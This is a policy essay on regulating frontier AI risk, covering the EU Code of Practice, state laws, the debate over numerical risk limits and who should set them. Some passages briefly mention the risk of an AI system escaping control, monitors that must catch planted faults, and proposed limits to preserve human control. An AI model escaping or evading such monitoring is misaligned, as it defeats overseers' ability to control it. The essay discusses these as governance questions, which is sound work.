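The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice. For each systemic risk, the Code requires a signatory to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Risk estimates are optional. The signatory must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, justify that method, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. It may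 continue to develop or sell the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

A framework that relied only on the word "severe" would seem to fall short of this. But each company defines its own tiers, so two signatories could accept very different risks. The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that look for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

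California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to promise little. It would be much easier for a prosecutor to prove that a company had exceeded a stated limit than to prove that its argument was not "strong".

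Under an audit law, such as the one in Illinois, an outside auditor looks for violations. How much the auditor can find depends on what the company has committed to. About once a year, Anthropic already commissions a review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer can confirm that the company wrote a Risk Report on time and that the right people approved it. To confirm that the risk was acceptable, the reviewer would also need a risk limit and an estimate of the risk to compare with it.

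### The dispute over numerical limits

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic wrote that a safety case should support a clear conclusion, "ideally a bound on the probability of catastrophe". Somebody then has to decide what bound is acceptable, and an executive who writes "1 in 1,000" has to defend that figure to the people who would bear the risk.

Koessler and colleagues worried that a strict limit rewards low estimates, and the effect can be large. If a risk model multiplies five uncertain quantities and the developer sets each at half its best estimate, the result is 32 times too low, even though each choice may look defensible and nobody has lied. A true risk of 1 in 5,000 then appears as 1 in 160,000 and meets a limit of 1 in 100,000.

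Critics also object that giving a number implies precision nobody has. Partly for this reason, experts at the Paris AI Action Summit had doubts about copying nuclear and aviation thresholds, which the OECD's summary reports under the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants also cautioned against applying one standard to every danger when the evidence differs, since cybercrime is well established and the risks from autonomous AI are newer. They also thought that favouring quantities can hide how much a probability limit depends on value judgements.

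These are good reasons to distrust a developer's estimate, but weaker reasons to leave out a numerical limit. "Sufficiently minimize" also depends on a value judgement, and the judgement is harder to see. Verbal standards are also at least as easy to exploit. To pass a numerical limit, a developer has to choose five favourable values, all of which an auditor can find, whereas a developer that only has to make a "strong argument" can declare that it has made one.

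A regulator does not always need a precise estimate. If the limit is 1 in 1 million and the estimates run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the system fails whichever estimate is right. Precision matters only when the limit falls within the range of estimates. The regulator can then require even the highest estimate to meet the limit, which gives the developer a reason to do research that would narrow the range. The developer might instead report a range that is too narrow, so an independent reviewer has to check the range as well as the best estimate.

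The two sides could agree on a numerical limit and on rules for the evidence, such as who makes the estimate and which part of the estimated range counts. When estimates are little more than guesses, as they are for the risk of an AI system escaping control, the regulator would have to rely mostly on measurable conditions that don't involve probabilities. For example, it could forbid live internet access during training or require a developer to show that its monitors catch faults testers have planted.

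### Who should set the limit

Developers increasingly say that they should not decide alone. Anthropic writes that it is probably best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are adequate. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that whether to let AI improve itself without human direction must depend on "informed democratic choices".

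On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would set the thresholds using several tests and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text.

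This would limit ability rather than risk, and it would be hard to check. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

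The case for letting governments set the limit is that companies profit from taking the risk while everyone else bears part of it. Unlike a single developer, a government can also limit the total risk from all developers and bind a company that refuses to join a voluntary scheme. Voters can remove a government whose limit they dislike.

One objection is that governments know less about AI than the companies do. This matters more for estimating a risk than for deciding how much of it to accept, which doesn't require knowing how a model works. A regulator can set the limit and require developers to estimate the risk, as nuclear regulators do.

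More troubling, governments may want the same generous risk limits as the companies. OpenAI observes that states increasingly connect the most powerful systems with national security and competitiveness. A government racing another may therefore allow more risk, and people in other countries would bear it without having a vote. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom, and the experts in Paris wanted civil society, academics and the public to help governments and developers set thresholds. Harmonised standards would let one country check another's estimates, but countries would still have to agree on how much risk each may impose on the rest.
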